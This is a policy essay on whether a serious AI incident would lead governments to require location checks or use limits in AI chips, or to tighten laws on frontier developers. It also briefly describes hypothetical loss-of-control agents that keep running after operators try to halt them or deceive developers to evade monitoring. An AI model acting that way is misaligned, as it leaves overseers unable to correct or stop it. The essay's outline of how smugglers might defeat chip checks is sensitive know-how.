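# Would a major AI incident lead governments to mandate controls in AI chips?

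## The possible incidents and the possible government responses

AI chips are specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models. The American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, and data centres link thousands of them together. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022. Over the same period, researchers and some legislators have proposed building controls into the chips that would let someone other than the owner check where a chip is, get reports on its use or stop it from doing certain kinds of work. Such a control is a *hardware-enabled mechanism*, whether it is in the silicon, the firmware (the low-level software that starts and runs the chip) or the server around it. A law that requires AI chips to have one is a *chip mandate*.

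If an AI system plays a part in a serious biological, cyber or autonomous-agent incident, governments might respond by mandating controls in AI chips, by regulating AI models and the companies that develop them, or by doing neither.

No set of past cases gives the odds of a chip mandate. Three things would have to happen first, and any of them might not. Investigators would have to establish that AI contributed to the incident. Politicians would have to decide that the remedy lies in hardware rather than in the conduct of one company. The hardware remedy would also have to exist, or at least look buildable, while people were still paying attention. The answer probably depends on the kind of incident too, because the term "AI incident" covers very different events.

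### Three kinds of incident

A *misuse incident* is harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of an AI system. In the biological case, someone who lacks the knowledge to make or spread a dangerous pathogen gets some of that knowledge from a model. This takes very little computing, just some conversations on hardware that is serving thousands of other people at the same time. Neither the location of the chips nor their workload would look unusual to someone monitoring them.

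A cyberattack is also misuse, but it uses more computing power. The attacker uses AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) to find and exploit weaknesses in a target such as a hospital network or a bank. Many copies of the agents may run for days. They leave traces on the victim's machines and, if a company hosts the model, in that company's records.

In a *loss-of-control incident*, an AI system acts outside its operators' intentions and they fail to stop it in time. This can happen without anyone intending harm. An agent with a legitimate task might break into systems its operators never meant it to touch, or keep running on other people's servers after its operators have tried to halt it. Hardware matters most directly in this kind of incident, because an agent has to run on chips, and anyone who can find those chips and switch them off can stop it.

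A real incident may fit more than one of these categories. For example, a criminal could launch an agent at one target and it could spread to fifty. The government response would then depend heavily on *attribution*, which means establishing whether AI contributed to the incident, which system it was and who is responsible. It would also depend on how the user got access to the model. Outsiders can use a *closed model* only through the servers of its developer or a partner, so some company holds logs and can cut a user off. Anyone with suitable hardware can download and run an *open-weight model*, and no company can recall it afterwards. People propose chip controls partly because hardware is one of the few things left to regulate once a dangerous model is in general circulation.

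### From the model to the chip

Governments could step in at many points. The table runs from rules that concern only the model to rules that change the chip.

| Response | What it requires, and of whom | Where it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Developer reporting | AI developers tell a regulator about serious incidents and disclose how they manage risk | Model |
| Pre-release testing or licensing | Developers test a model, or let outsiders test it, before release; under licensing they also wait for permission | Model |
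| Limits on open-weight release | Developers keep the parameters of the most capable models off public download | Model |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Cloud companies establish who is renting large amounts of computing, and refuse or report some of them | Data centre |
| Power to shut down a data centre | Operators cut power or network access on an official order, and keep the means to do it fast | Data centre |
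| Location verification | Chip designers supply chips that can answer a location check, and owners keep them answering | Chip |
| Chips that enforce limits on use | Chip designers build chips that refuse certain work, or that stop without a valid licence | Chip |

Reporting, testing and release limits are *model-level rules*. Some US states and the European Union already have laws of this type. The rules lower in the table are *compute-level rules*, which apply to computing power. Only those in the last two rows impose requirements on the chip itself, so counting every compute-level rule as a chip mandate would make a mandate seem more likely than it is.

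A US rule from November 2026 is an example of a strict control that requires no changes to the chips themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, wanted to stop Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips from renting them in third countries. BIS (2026) described the aim as bringing the controls on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau.

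The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip launched in 2022, has just under 16,000 units, so about 760 of them reach the threshold. Sites that share work over a network count as one. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

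To comply with all this, companies must know their customers, count chips and file applications. None of the main provisions that Morrison Foerster lists requires a new function in a chip. The rule tightened control over computing, but it also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, including its export classification for model weights (the trained parameters), which BIS had said in May 2025 it would not enforce.

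### How a chip can prove its identity and its location

Location verification, the chip-level measure closest to use, relies on fairly simple cryptography. The manufacturer places a secret number, the private key, inside each chip and keeps a matching public key. To check the chip, a server sends it a new random number. The chip signs the number with its private key, and the server uses the public key to confirm that only this chip could have made the signature. The random number changes every time, so a recording of an earlier reply won't work. Engineers call this process attestation, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) notes that advanced AI chips already contain the unique keys it needs.

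That settles which chip is answering. To find out where it is, the server also times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes time $t$ and the signal travels at speed $v$, the chip can be no farther away than

$$d = \tfrac{1}{2}\,t\,v.$$

If a server in Singapore gets a correctly signed reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in empty space, the chip could be at most 1,500 kilometres away, which is not far enough to reach the Chinese island of Hainan. The exporter therefore knows that the chip is not in China, but not much about where in South-East Asia it is.

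*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) states formally that a dishonest host can lengthen the delay but cannot shorten it below the signal's true travel time. A fast reply is therefore strong proof that the chip is nearby. A slow reply might mean that the chip is far away, that the network is busy or that the owner is stalling, so it gives a regulator reason to investigate but does not establish where the chip is.

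The regulator can locate a chip more precisely with several servers, because each delay gives a distance and the chip should lie where the distances agree. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies two difficulties, turning a delay into a distance and combining distances that do not quite agree, which arise largely because cables rarely follow straight lines. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate of about 20 miles at best from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. In the tests in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, the margin was 79 kilometres for one chip with servers close by and 298 kilometres for another whose nearest trusted server was farther away. That is accurate enough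 to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in.

Satellite positioning would be far more precise than timed replies, but *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, judges timed replies much harder to fake. CSET's researchers came to a similar view after comparing physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. They wanted a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. One of them, Jacob Feldgoise, said in an interview for Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that only physical inspections and timed replies met all four criteria. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did. Feldgoise added that timed replies still have serious limitations.

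A chip in a crate or a warehouse has no power and so cannot respond to a location check, as *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out. A smuggler who extracted a chip's private key could also install it in a machine in an approved country and let that machine respond while the real chip worked elsewhere. For this reason, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) treats physical protection of the key as the main way to make such checks more trustworthy. A location check also does not show what a chip is computing, so a chip in an approved data centre would pass even if it were being used to attack a power grid.

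### What firmware can do and what needs new silicon

Since recent chips already hold keys, location checks mostly need software. IAPS found a pure-software version feasible and relatively cheap. Engineers have built a rudimentary one on the H100, and *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* reports that Nvidia has confirmed it is developing its own. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly called chip-tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports such a mandate, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could track its chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when reporters asked it to confirm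 this. Since a working prototype exists, the main open question seems to be how well the checks would withstand a determined smuggler.

Because the owner has the machine, they may try to remove a firmware control by reinstalling the version from before the update that added it. Chips can refuse older versions, a feature known as rollback protection, and H100s appear to have it. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the current form is probably not secure enough, so a firmware control meant to withstand a hostile owner could still require new chips.

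Limits on use are harder still. One design would have the chip stop working unless it regularly received a fresh signed licence; another would restrict how many chips can work together. Either would have to withstand attacks by someone with physical access to the chip and a lot of money at stake. The most developed proposal, the "flexible hardware-enabled guarantee" (FlexHEG), requires new hardware. It pairs the AI chip with a secure processor, protected against tampering, that enforces rules on what the chip may do. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that adding location checks to such a device would probably take less than a year. It also estimates that a strong version of the device would make those checks unnecessary, because regulators could rely on it to enforce the rules wherever the chip was.

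A government could act faster with controls that need only a firmware update than with controls that need new silicon. A firmware update can reach the *installed base*, meaning all the AI chips already sold and in use, if owners install it. New silicon reaches only chips that haven't been made yet. Soon after an incident, a government could plausibly get location checks on many recent chips. Chips that limit their own use would first have to be developed and produced, and older chips would keep running in the meantime.

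### What governments require now

As of 5 December 2026, no government appears to require a governance feature in AI chips. The United States is the closest to doing so. Its Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require tracking of advanced chips sent abroad. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the Act gained the last approval it needed to be added to the annual defence bill. Congress has not yet passed it. The Act might not require a feature in the chips themselves, because on-site audits could satisfy the tracking requirement in a March committee version quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

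Private contracts have moved faster than the law. On 30 November Nvidia said that it would require "neoclouds" (cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Voltgrid News noted that the company gave no start date. The requirement is Nvidia's own condition of business, so Nvidia can relax it.

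Smuggling is the motive in both cases. If Congress passes the bill this month, the United States will have a chip-tracking law that no AI disaster prompted. The forecast would then be about whether an incident could get such a law extended from exported chips to domestic ones, or from tracking a chip's location to monitoring what it does.

### How incidents change policy

In *After Disaster* (1997), the American political scientist Thomas Birkland gave the standard account of why some disasters lead governments to act. He defined a *focusing event* as one that is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or points to greater harm to come, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at virtually the same time. The last condition explains much of the event's effect. Officials and companies normally know about a problem before anyone else and can decide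 how to describe it. When everyone finds out together, they lose that head start, and groups that have long wanted a change gain an audience. Their opponents try to present the event as a fluke or as somebody else's fault.

Some AI incidents would fit this definition better than others. A disease outbreak unfolds over weeks, and the public might learn of an AI model's role only months later, when the debate is already focused on laboratories or vaccines. Cyberattacks are common, and victims often don't disclose them. A runaway agent would be novel, but its operator would usually know before anyone else. The closest fit is probably a sudden, visible incident whose origin is clear within days, such as an agent cutting off a city's electricity.

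Attention to a problem does not by itself produce legislation, and *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon, is more useful for explaining how one leads to the other. It describes three largely independent streams. In the first, people come to see some condition as a problem. In the second, specialists draft and refine proposals, often for years and often before there is any problem to attach them to. The third is politics, which includes elections, the public mood and who holds which office. Policy changes when the streams meet, in what Kingdon called a policy window, usually because a persistent advocate ties a favourite proposal to the problem of the moment. Windows close quickly, sometimes simply because nobody had a workable proposal ready.

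Kingdon also thought that proposals last in the specialists' stream only if they look technically feasible, fit the values of the people who must adopt them and seem likely to survive objections over cost and politics. Location checks have a prototype, a vendor deploying tracking software and a bill before Congress. Their advocates assembled this package to deal with smuggling, but they could also offer it after an AI incident, whether or not knowing where the chips were would have prevented the incident. Reporting and testing rules are further along, since several jurisdictions already have them in statute and would only need to extend them. Chips that limit their own use still exist mainly in research papers.

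## The case that an incident would lead to chip mandates

The argument for expecting a chip mandate starts from what a government can get hold of. A trained model is a file, and someone who has it can copy it onto a drive and carry it across a border. An advanced AI chip is a physical object that needs a lot of power and cooling, and it usually works in a building full of others like it. In full, the argument goes like this:

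1. Advanced chips are physical and countable, and few firms design them, so a government can control the supply by regulating those firms.
2. Model-level rules cannot recall weights that a developer has already released, and they do not bind developers in other countries.
3. After a shock, governments take up proposals that specialists have already drafted.
4. Chip controls are among those proposals.
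5. So after a serious AI incident, governments will turn to chips.

The first premise, the chokepoint argument, is probably the most secure. Because Nvidia designs most advanced AI chips, a rule that binds Nvidia covers most of the new supply, wherever it ends up. Lawmakers also already have a definition of the chips they would regulate. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), a chip-tracking proposal from the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga, uses the numbered categories that export-control law already applies to AI chips. It leaves out ordinary central processors, chips that mainly route network traffic and anything not meant for a data centre. It puts the duty on firms that design chips and exempts those that only fabricate them. A dangerous model is harder to define, since users can change what a model can do by retraining it or giving it new tools.

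The second premise is true, but chip controls would solve only part of the problem it describes. If investigators traced an attack to an open-weight model from a foreign laboratory, American officials would have nothing to withdraw and might have no company to fine. They could still put conditions on the American chips that such laboratories buy, but that works only while the laboratories want American chips. Huizenga's text provides for the possibility that they stop. It would require the Commerce Department to assess every year how competitive foreign chips had become, and would let the department waive the requirements if it found, among other things, that they unduly burdened American competitiveness.

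The argument is weakest in the step from its premises to its conclusion. The premises show that chip controls would be available and that model-level rules would leave gaps. But governments often adopt rules with gaps, and specialists have drafted plenty of model-level rules too. The argument must also assume that politicians would notice this particular gap and care about it. They might well do so after an incident involving a foreign or open-weight model. If the incident involved an American company's closed model, politicians could question and punish the company, and the gap would hardly come up.

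### The Chip Security Act

The best evidence for the third and fourth premises is the Chip Security Act, the chip-control proposal closest to becoming American law. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it on 8 May 2025. Huizenga introduced a House version a week later, with the Democrat Bill Foster as co-lead. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy organisation that endorses the bill, lists four members from each party in the original House group. BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, lists six Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors of the Senate version.

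The sponsors justify the bills as a way to stop smuggling. *Cotton Introduces Bill to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Chips to America’s Adversaries*, from Cotton's office, describes his bill as a way to keep American chips from adversaries such as China. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) presented the House bill as a response to reports that restricted chips were reaching China. Faisal quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who supports the bill, as saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". Neither the sponsors nor Warren cited a biological, cyber or autonomous-agent incident, and no provision of Huizenga's June 2026 text refers to one.

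That text is also much weaker than the original. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would have required location verification on the chips themselves within 180 days, which is a chip mandate in the strict sense. The table compares the original with the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, drawing on Rehman's comparison of the two, and with the amendment that Huizenga offered to the annual defence bill in June.

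| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exported chips need | Location verification | A "chip security mechanism", which can be an on-site audit | The same, as far as it fits Commerce's own recommendations |
| Deadline | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Reports of failed checks or tampering | Required | Required | Optional |
| First study of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years | Within two years |
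| Commerce's duty if it finds stronger mechanisms appropriate | It must require them | It may require them | It may require them |

Under the June text, Commerce could accept periodic audits or a statement from a trusted company that all its chips are accounted for. It could also require timed location checks, but does not have to. The bill therefore began as a chip mandate and became a chip-tracking bill that lets Commerce decide whether to impose one. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, assumes that pressure from the semiconductor industry lengthened the deadlines. In a letter quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, trade associations had called the tracking requirements "burdensome".

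Before the House bill appeared, Foster told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and to stop them from starting up without a proper export licence. The second, stronger control would have limited use, which is much closer than tracking to what a government might want after an agent had run out of control. The June text does not contain it, and provides that nothing in the text directs Commerce to require a feature that may hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch.

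### What the Nvidia scandal did for the bill

In November 2026 the bill got something like a focusing event, though not an AI incident. News reports alleged that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a woman whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Lawmakers and advocates soon told reporters that Congress was more likely to tighten China's access to AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026). On 12 November the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, spoke of a growing consensus on limiting chip exports. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) counted at least four bills that lawmakers were pressing for. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico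 passage quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). That cleared the way for adding the Act to the defence bill, whose final wording could still differ from the June text.

This sequence fits Kingdon's account very well. Lawmakers responded to the scandal by taking up existing bills rather than writing new ones. One of these, the Chip Security Act, was an 18-month-old tracking bill that could neither have prevented nor revealed the alleged relationship. The bill and the scandal had only a company and a country in common. If that loose connection was enough for lawmakers to take up the bill, advocates of chip controls have reason to think an AI disaster would be enough too.

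One reason to discount this is that the bill was moving before the scandal. Huizenga (2025), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8*, had already drafted it as an addition to the previous year's defence bill, and Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported in July that three export-control measures were on their way into this year's. The scandal may only have sped things up, though it does seem to have weakened the opposition. In 2025 Nvidia lobbied, with support from the White House, to have a similar measure removed from the defence package. At the hearing on 3 December, Senator Jim Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting Banks's chip-export bill and that Huang now said he supported it.

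The other reason is that the scandal and the bills were both about Nvidia and China. If an AI agent shut down hospitals in Ohio, people would ask about the agent, its developer and the hospitals' security well before they asked where Nvidia's exports had gone.

The defence bill may be more relevant to a future AI incident than the spy scandal is. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so a proposal that misses one can wait for the next. In *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Marketplace that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in this bill because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures pass at up to 65 percent. His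 estimate is for a package of export controls in a year with a spy scandal, and there is no reason to think a domestic chip mandate would have as good a chance after an AI incident.

### The advice to build the controls early

Supporters of chip controls often make a recommendation that is easy to confuse with the forecast. They say that engineers should develop the controls now, so that the controls exist when the political will arrives. Someone can accept that advice and still think a mandate unlikely. Suppose that a mandate requires an incident to open a policy window ($W$), a workable control to be ready at the time ($R$), and legislators to choose it over the alternatives ($A$). Then

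$$P(\text{mandate}) = P(W)\,P(R \mid W)\,P(A \mid W, R).$$

In an invented example, an incident has a 40 percent chance of opening a policy window, a control has a 10 percent chance of being ready, and legislators then have a 50 percent chance of choosing it, so the chance of a mandate is 2 percent. If early work raises the chance that a control is ready to 60 percent, the chance of a mandate rises to 12 percent. On these numbers, the early work is well worth doing for anyone who wants a mandate, but an incident is still unlikely to lead to one.

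The advice to build chip controls early counts slightly against the forecast. If governments could be relied on to produce these controls after a disaster, there would be less need to build them beforehand. People who press for early work evidently fear that the opportunity to mandate controls would pass before any were ready.

How much early work matters depends on the control. Location checks run mostly on software and already have a prototype. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues that the remaining obstacle is partly a catch-22, because trade associations want engineers to validate the technology at global scale before the law requires it, but nobody will deploy it at that scale without a requirement. Nvidia's plan to make foreign cloud companies run its tracking software may partly solve this problem.

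For limits on use, the case for starting early is much stronger. FlexHEG's secure processor, for example, would have to be in production before any government could require it. A legislature that first heard of the idea just after a disaster could fund research or set a distant deadline, but it could not get the chips that year. Any international agreement on AI that relied on such devices would face the same delay.

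The Chip Security Act would do some of this preparation, but slowly. If the June text became law this month, Commerce would owe Congress a report on possible mechanisms by about July 2027, proposed rules by September and a final rule by December. The first study of stronger mechanisms would be due at the end of 2028, and Commerce would then have up to two years to require any it found appropriate. Rehman points out that this adds up to about four years, and worries that the more dangerous AI systems may arrive sooner. If an incident happened in the spring of 2027, Commerce would still be gathering comments from industry. If it happened in 2029, officials would have a tracking system in operation and a recent study of what else chips could do.

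### From smuggled chips to a disaster at home

One objection is that the June text, written to catch smugglers, is a poor template for responding to a disaster at home. Its requirements cover chips sent to or moved within foreign countries, and owners must show that nobody has diverted them to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under an American arms embargo or another that Commerce names. Separate clauses specify that the text does not direct Commerce to apply any requirement to chips in the United States, or to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. An agent could escape its operators' control in a Virginia data centre while every chip involved was where its owner had said it was.

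Supporters can reply that a feature adopted for one purpose can serve another. For example, the bill would let Commerce keep a record of where each exported chip is and who is using it. Rehman wants that record to be compulsory, partly because it could later help governments check compliance with an AI treaty. Inspectors would need the same record to look for undeclared training runs as to look for smugglers.

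The reply is convincing about location checks. Once Nvidia had firmware that could respond to them, and there were servers to send them and officials to read the results, covering American data centres would mostly require changing the law. Nvidia would have little technical reason to leave the function out of chips sold in the United States. In a crisis, asking Congress to extend a working system would be a much smaller request than asking it to create a new one.

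The case is less convincing for limits on use, because knowing where a chip is does not give anyone the means to stop it. The June text does leave room for such limits, since the later studies must cover ways to prevent tampering and any other method that Commerce considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described a draft of the bill that similarly put off more invasive controls, such as slowing a chip down or having it report on its work, until after a feasibility study. CSIS also read that draft as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process. The June wording is looser, stating only that the text does not *direct* Commerce to require such features. A disaster during one of these yearly studies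 would give officials a reason to look harder at the invasive options, which they could then include in the study.

All of this depends on choices that Commerce has not made. If it required only audits and company statements, the chips would have no new feature to reuse, and a government that wanted one after an incident would have to develop almost all of it then. The exclusions could also be hard to remove, because they may be part of why enough people accepted the bill, and removing them would mean renegotiating that compromise. Talk of second uses could also make the anti-smuggling check harder to pass, because a foreign buyer who might accept that check has more to fear from a chip that the US government might later be able to switch off.

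The Chip Security Act would need hardly any adapting for one sort of incident, though. Suppose that a group abroad ran a large cyberattack with an open-weight model, and that investigators traced the agents to a data centre full of smuggled Nvidia chips. There would be no American developer to hold responsible and no model to recall, and chip smuggling, which the bill was written to address, would have contributed directly to the harm. Politicians could easily demand location checks in every exported chip, with audits no longer accepted as a substitute.

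## The case that an incident would lead to rules on models and developers

After most AI incidents, politicians could blame a specific product, and Congress could summon the chief executive of the company behind it. Laws on AI developers already exist, and a short amendment could tighten them. Legislators are also familiar with tests, audits and lawsuits, but few could explain how firmware proves a chip's location.

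Events in June 2026 give this argument some support. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The scheme is voluntary, and the order includes a clause against reading it as authority for mandatory licensing. Ten days later, as Mills reported in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (2026), the Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving foreigners, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. The department was reacting to a reported way around the models' safeguards that could have given users unrestricted help finding and exploiting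 software flaws. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off worldwide. Commerce lifted the requirement on 30 June.

Commerce also runs the export controls on chips, but in this case it applied export law to a model. No chip rule would have closed this gap, and the same will be true of many incidents that start with a flaw in one company's product. But an 18-day order to one company is an emergency measure, and it is weak evidence of what Congress would enact afterward.

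### What the existing laws require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first American law on the safety of the most advanced models, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow it closely. All three define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

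The three laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Legislators in three states have therefore already treated biological, cyber and loss-of-control incidents as risks for developers to manage.

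Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. They also regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to general-purpose models on the European market wherever the developer is based. All developers of such models must provide some documentation, with exceptions for open-source models. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which by default are those trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Their developers must test them (including with simulated attacks), reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

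The table compares the four laws. The New York column is based on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois column is based mostly on the summary in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act (systemic-risk models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
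| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Compulsory independent audit | No | No | Yearly | No |
| Filing with the regulator | None needed to operate | Needed to operate | Needed to operate | Notice that a model meets the threshold |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

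The state laws matter beyond the three states because developers offer the same models nationwide. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, and lawmakers cited by Dougherty (2026) estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market.

### What an amendment could change

In California, the most likely first change is to the definition of an incident. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury, and must report other harm if it results from a catastrophic risk. If an agent escaped its developer's control and did $300 million of damage to hospital networks without injuring anyone, the developer would apparently have no duty to report it, unless the agent had also deceived the developer to get around its monitoring. After an incident like that, legislators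 could lower the threshold for reporting, cut the reporting deadline to New York's 72 hours and copy the audit clause from Illinois. They will also have regular opportunities to amend the law, because a state department must recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of who is covered.

New York could turn its registration scheme for large AI developers into a licensing scheme with a short amendment. From January 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers little more than names, addresses, owners and contacts, but the legislature could let officials refuse or cancel a filing on safety grounds. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the office running the scheme has rulemaking authority, so smaller changes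 might not need the legislature.

Illinois has the same filing rule, but the penalty is weak. A developer that failed to file would pay $1,000 a day under a version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage. The audit is a more promising target for amendment. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards, so a company with a lax framework could pass. An amendment could give auditors an outside standard, or bring the first audits forward from 2028.

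The European Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Compulsory independent testing would probably need an amendment to the Act. The Commission can already restrict or withdraw a model in some circumstances, which might make new legislation seem less urgent.

These changes could happen fast. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) dates the bill that rewrote the RAISE Act to 6 January 2026, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 27 March, less than twelve weeks later. But she had already agreed on changes before signing the original law in December, and many of them weakened it. The amendment narrowed the group of developers with the heaviest duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York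 Amends the RAISE Act*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the final law had lower fines than the original proposal and dropped the third-party audits included in earlier drafts. The episode is good evidence that legislators can amend such a law within a few months, but not that they would choose to make it stricter.

### The stricter bill that California vetoed

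California's legislature already passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in August 2024, but Newsom vetoed it a month later. The bill would have covered models whose training took more than $10^{26}$ operations and cost more than $100 million. Developers would have had to be able to shut such a model down completely and to hire an independent auditor every year. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. Fines could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, so the maximum for any covered model would have been at least $10 million, at least ten times the maximum under SB 53.

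Newsom objected that SB 1047 regulated models based on their size and cost, without considering whether they were used in risky settings. The bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, introduced the milder SB 53 in 2025, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* recounts. If a disaster happened while SB 53 was in force, Wiener's allies could argue that California had already tried the milder bill, and they would have the text of SB 1047 ready.

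SB 1047 would also have required companies running large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to shut off everything those customers were running. An operator with that power could halt a runaway agent on rented machines without any change to the chips. Mills reported that an order Newsom signed on 18 September 2026 directs officials to explore an AI "kill switch". They could recommend putting one in the chip, but SB 1047, the draft California already has, makes developers and data centres responsible for shutdown.

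### Proposals in Congress

Congress has not yet passed a general law on frontier models. It has dozens of bills to regulate or promote the AI industry, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The table lists the main proposals that would affect the release or oversight of advanced models.

| Proposal | Backers | What it would do | Status |
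|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Senators Hawley (Republican) and Blumenthal (Democrat) | Make developers put advanced models through an Energy Department testing programme before deploying them | Introduced September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act | Representatives Obernolte, Franklin (Republicans) and Trahan (Democrat) | Require risk assessments, independent audits and incident reports, depending on the developer's size | Introduced July 2026 |
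| Senate draft | Senators Thune, Cruz (Republicans) and Klobuchar (Democrat) | Create a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models | Under negotiation in September 2026, with no published text |
| American AI Security Act | Representatives Gottheimer (Democrat) and Lawler (Republican) | Require review by the National Security Agency before release | Introduced September 2026 |
| Cantwell framework | Senator Cantwell (Democrat) | Give the federal government a role in testing | Principles published October 2026 |

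The Senate draft is the most surprising because John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, are writing it. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays Reuters reporting, companies would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and could challenge in federal court a decision to block a model. If Republican leaders will discuss a power to block releases now, they would presumably find it easier to support after a disaster. However, negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests, and Cruz had already cancelled one working session on AI legislation.

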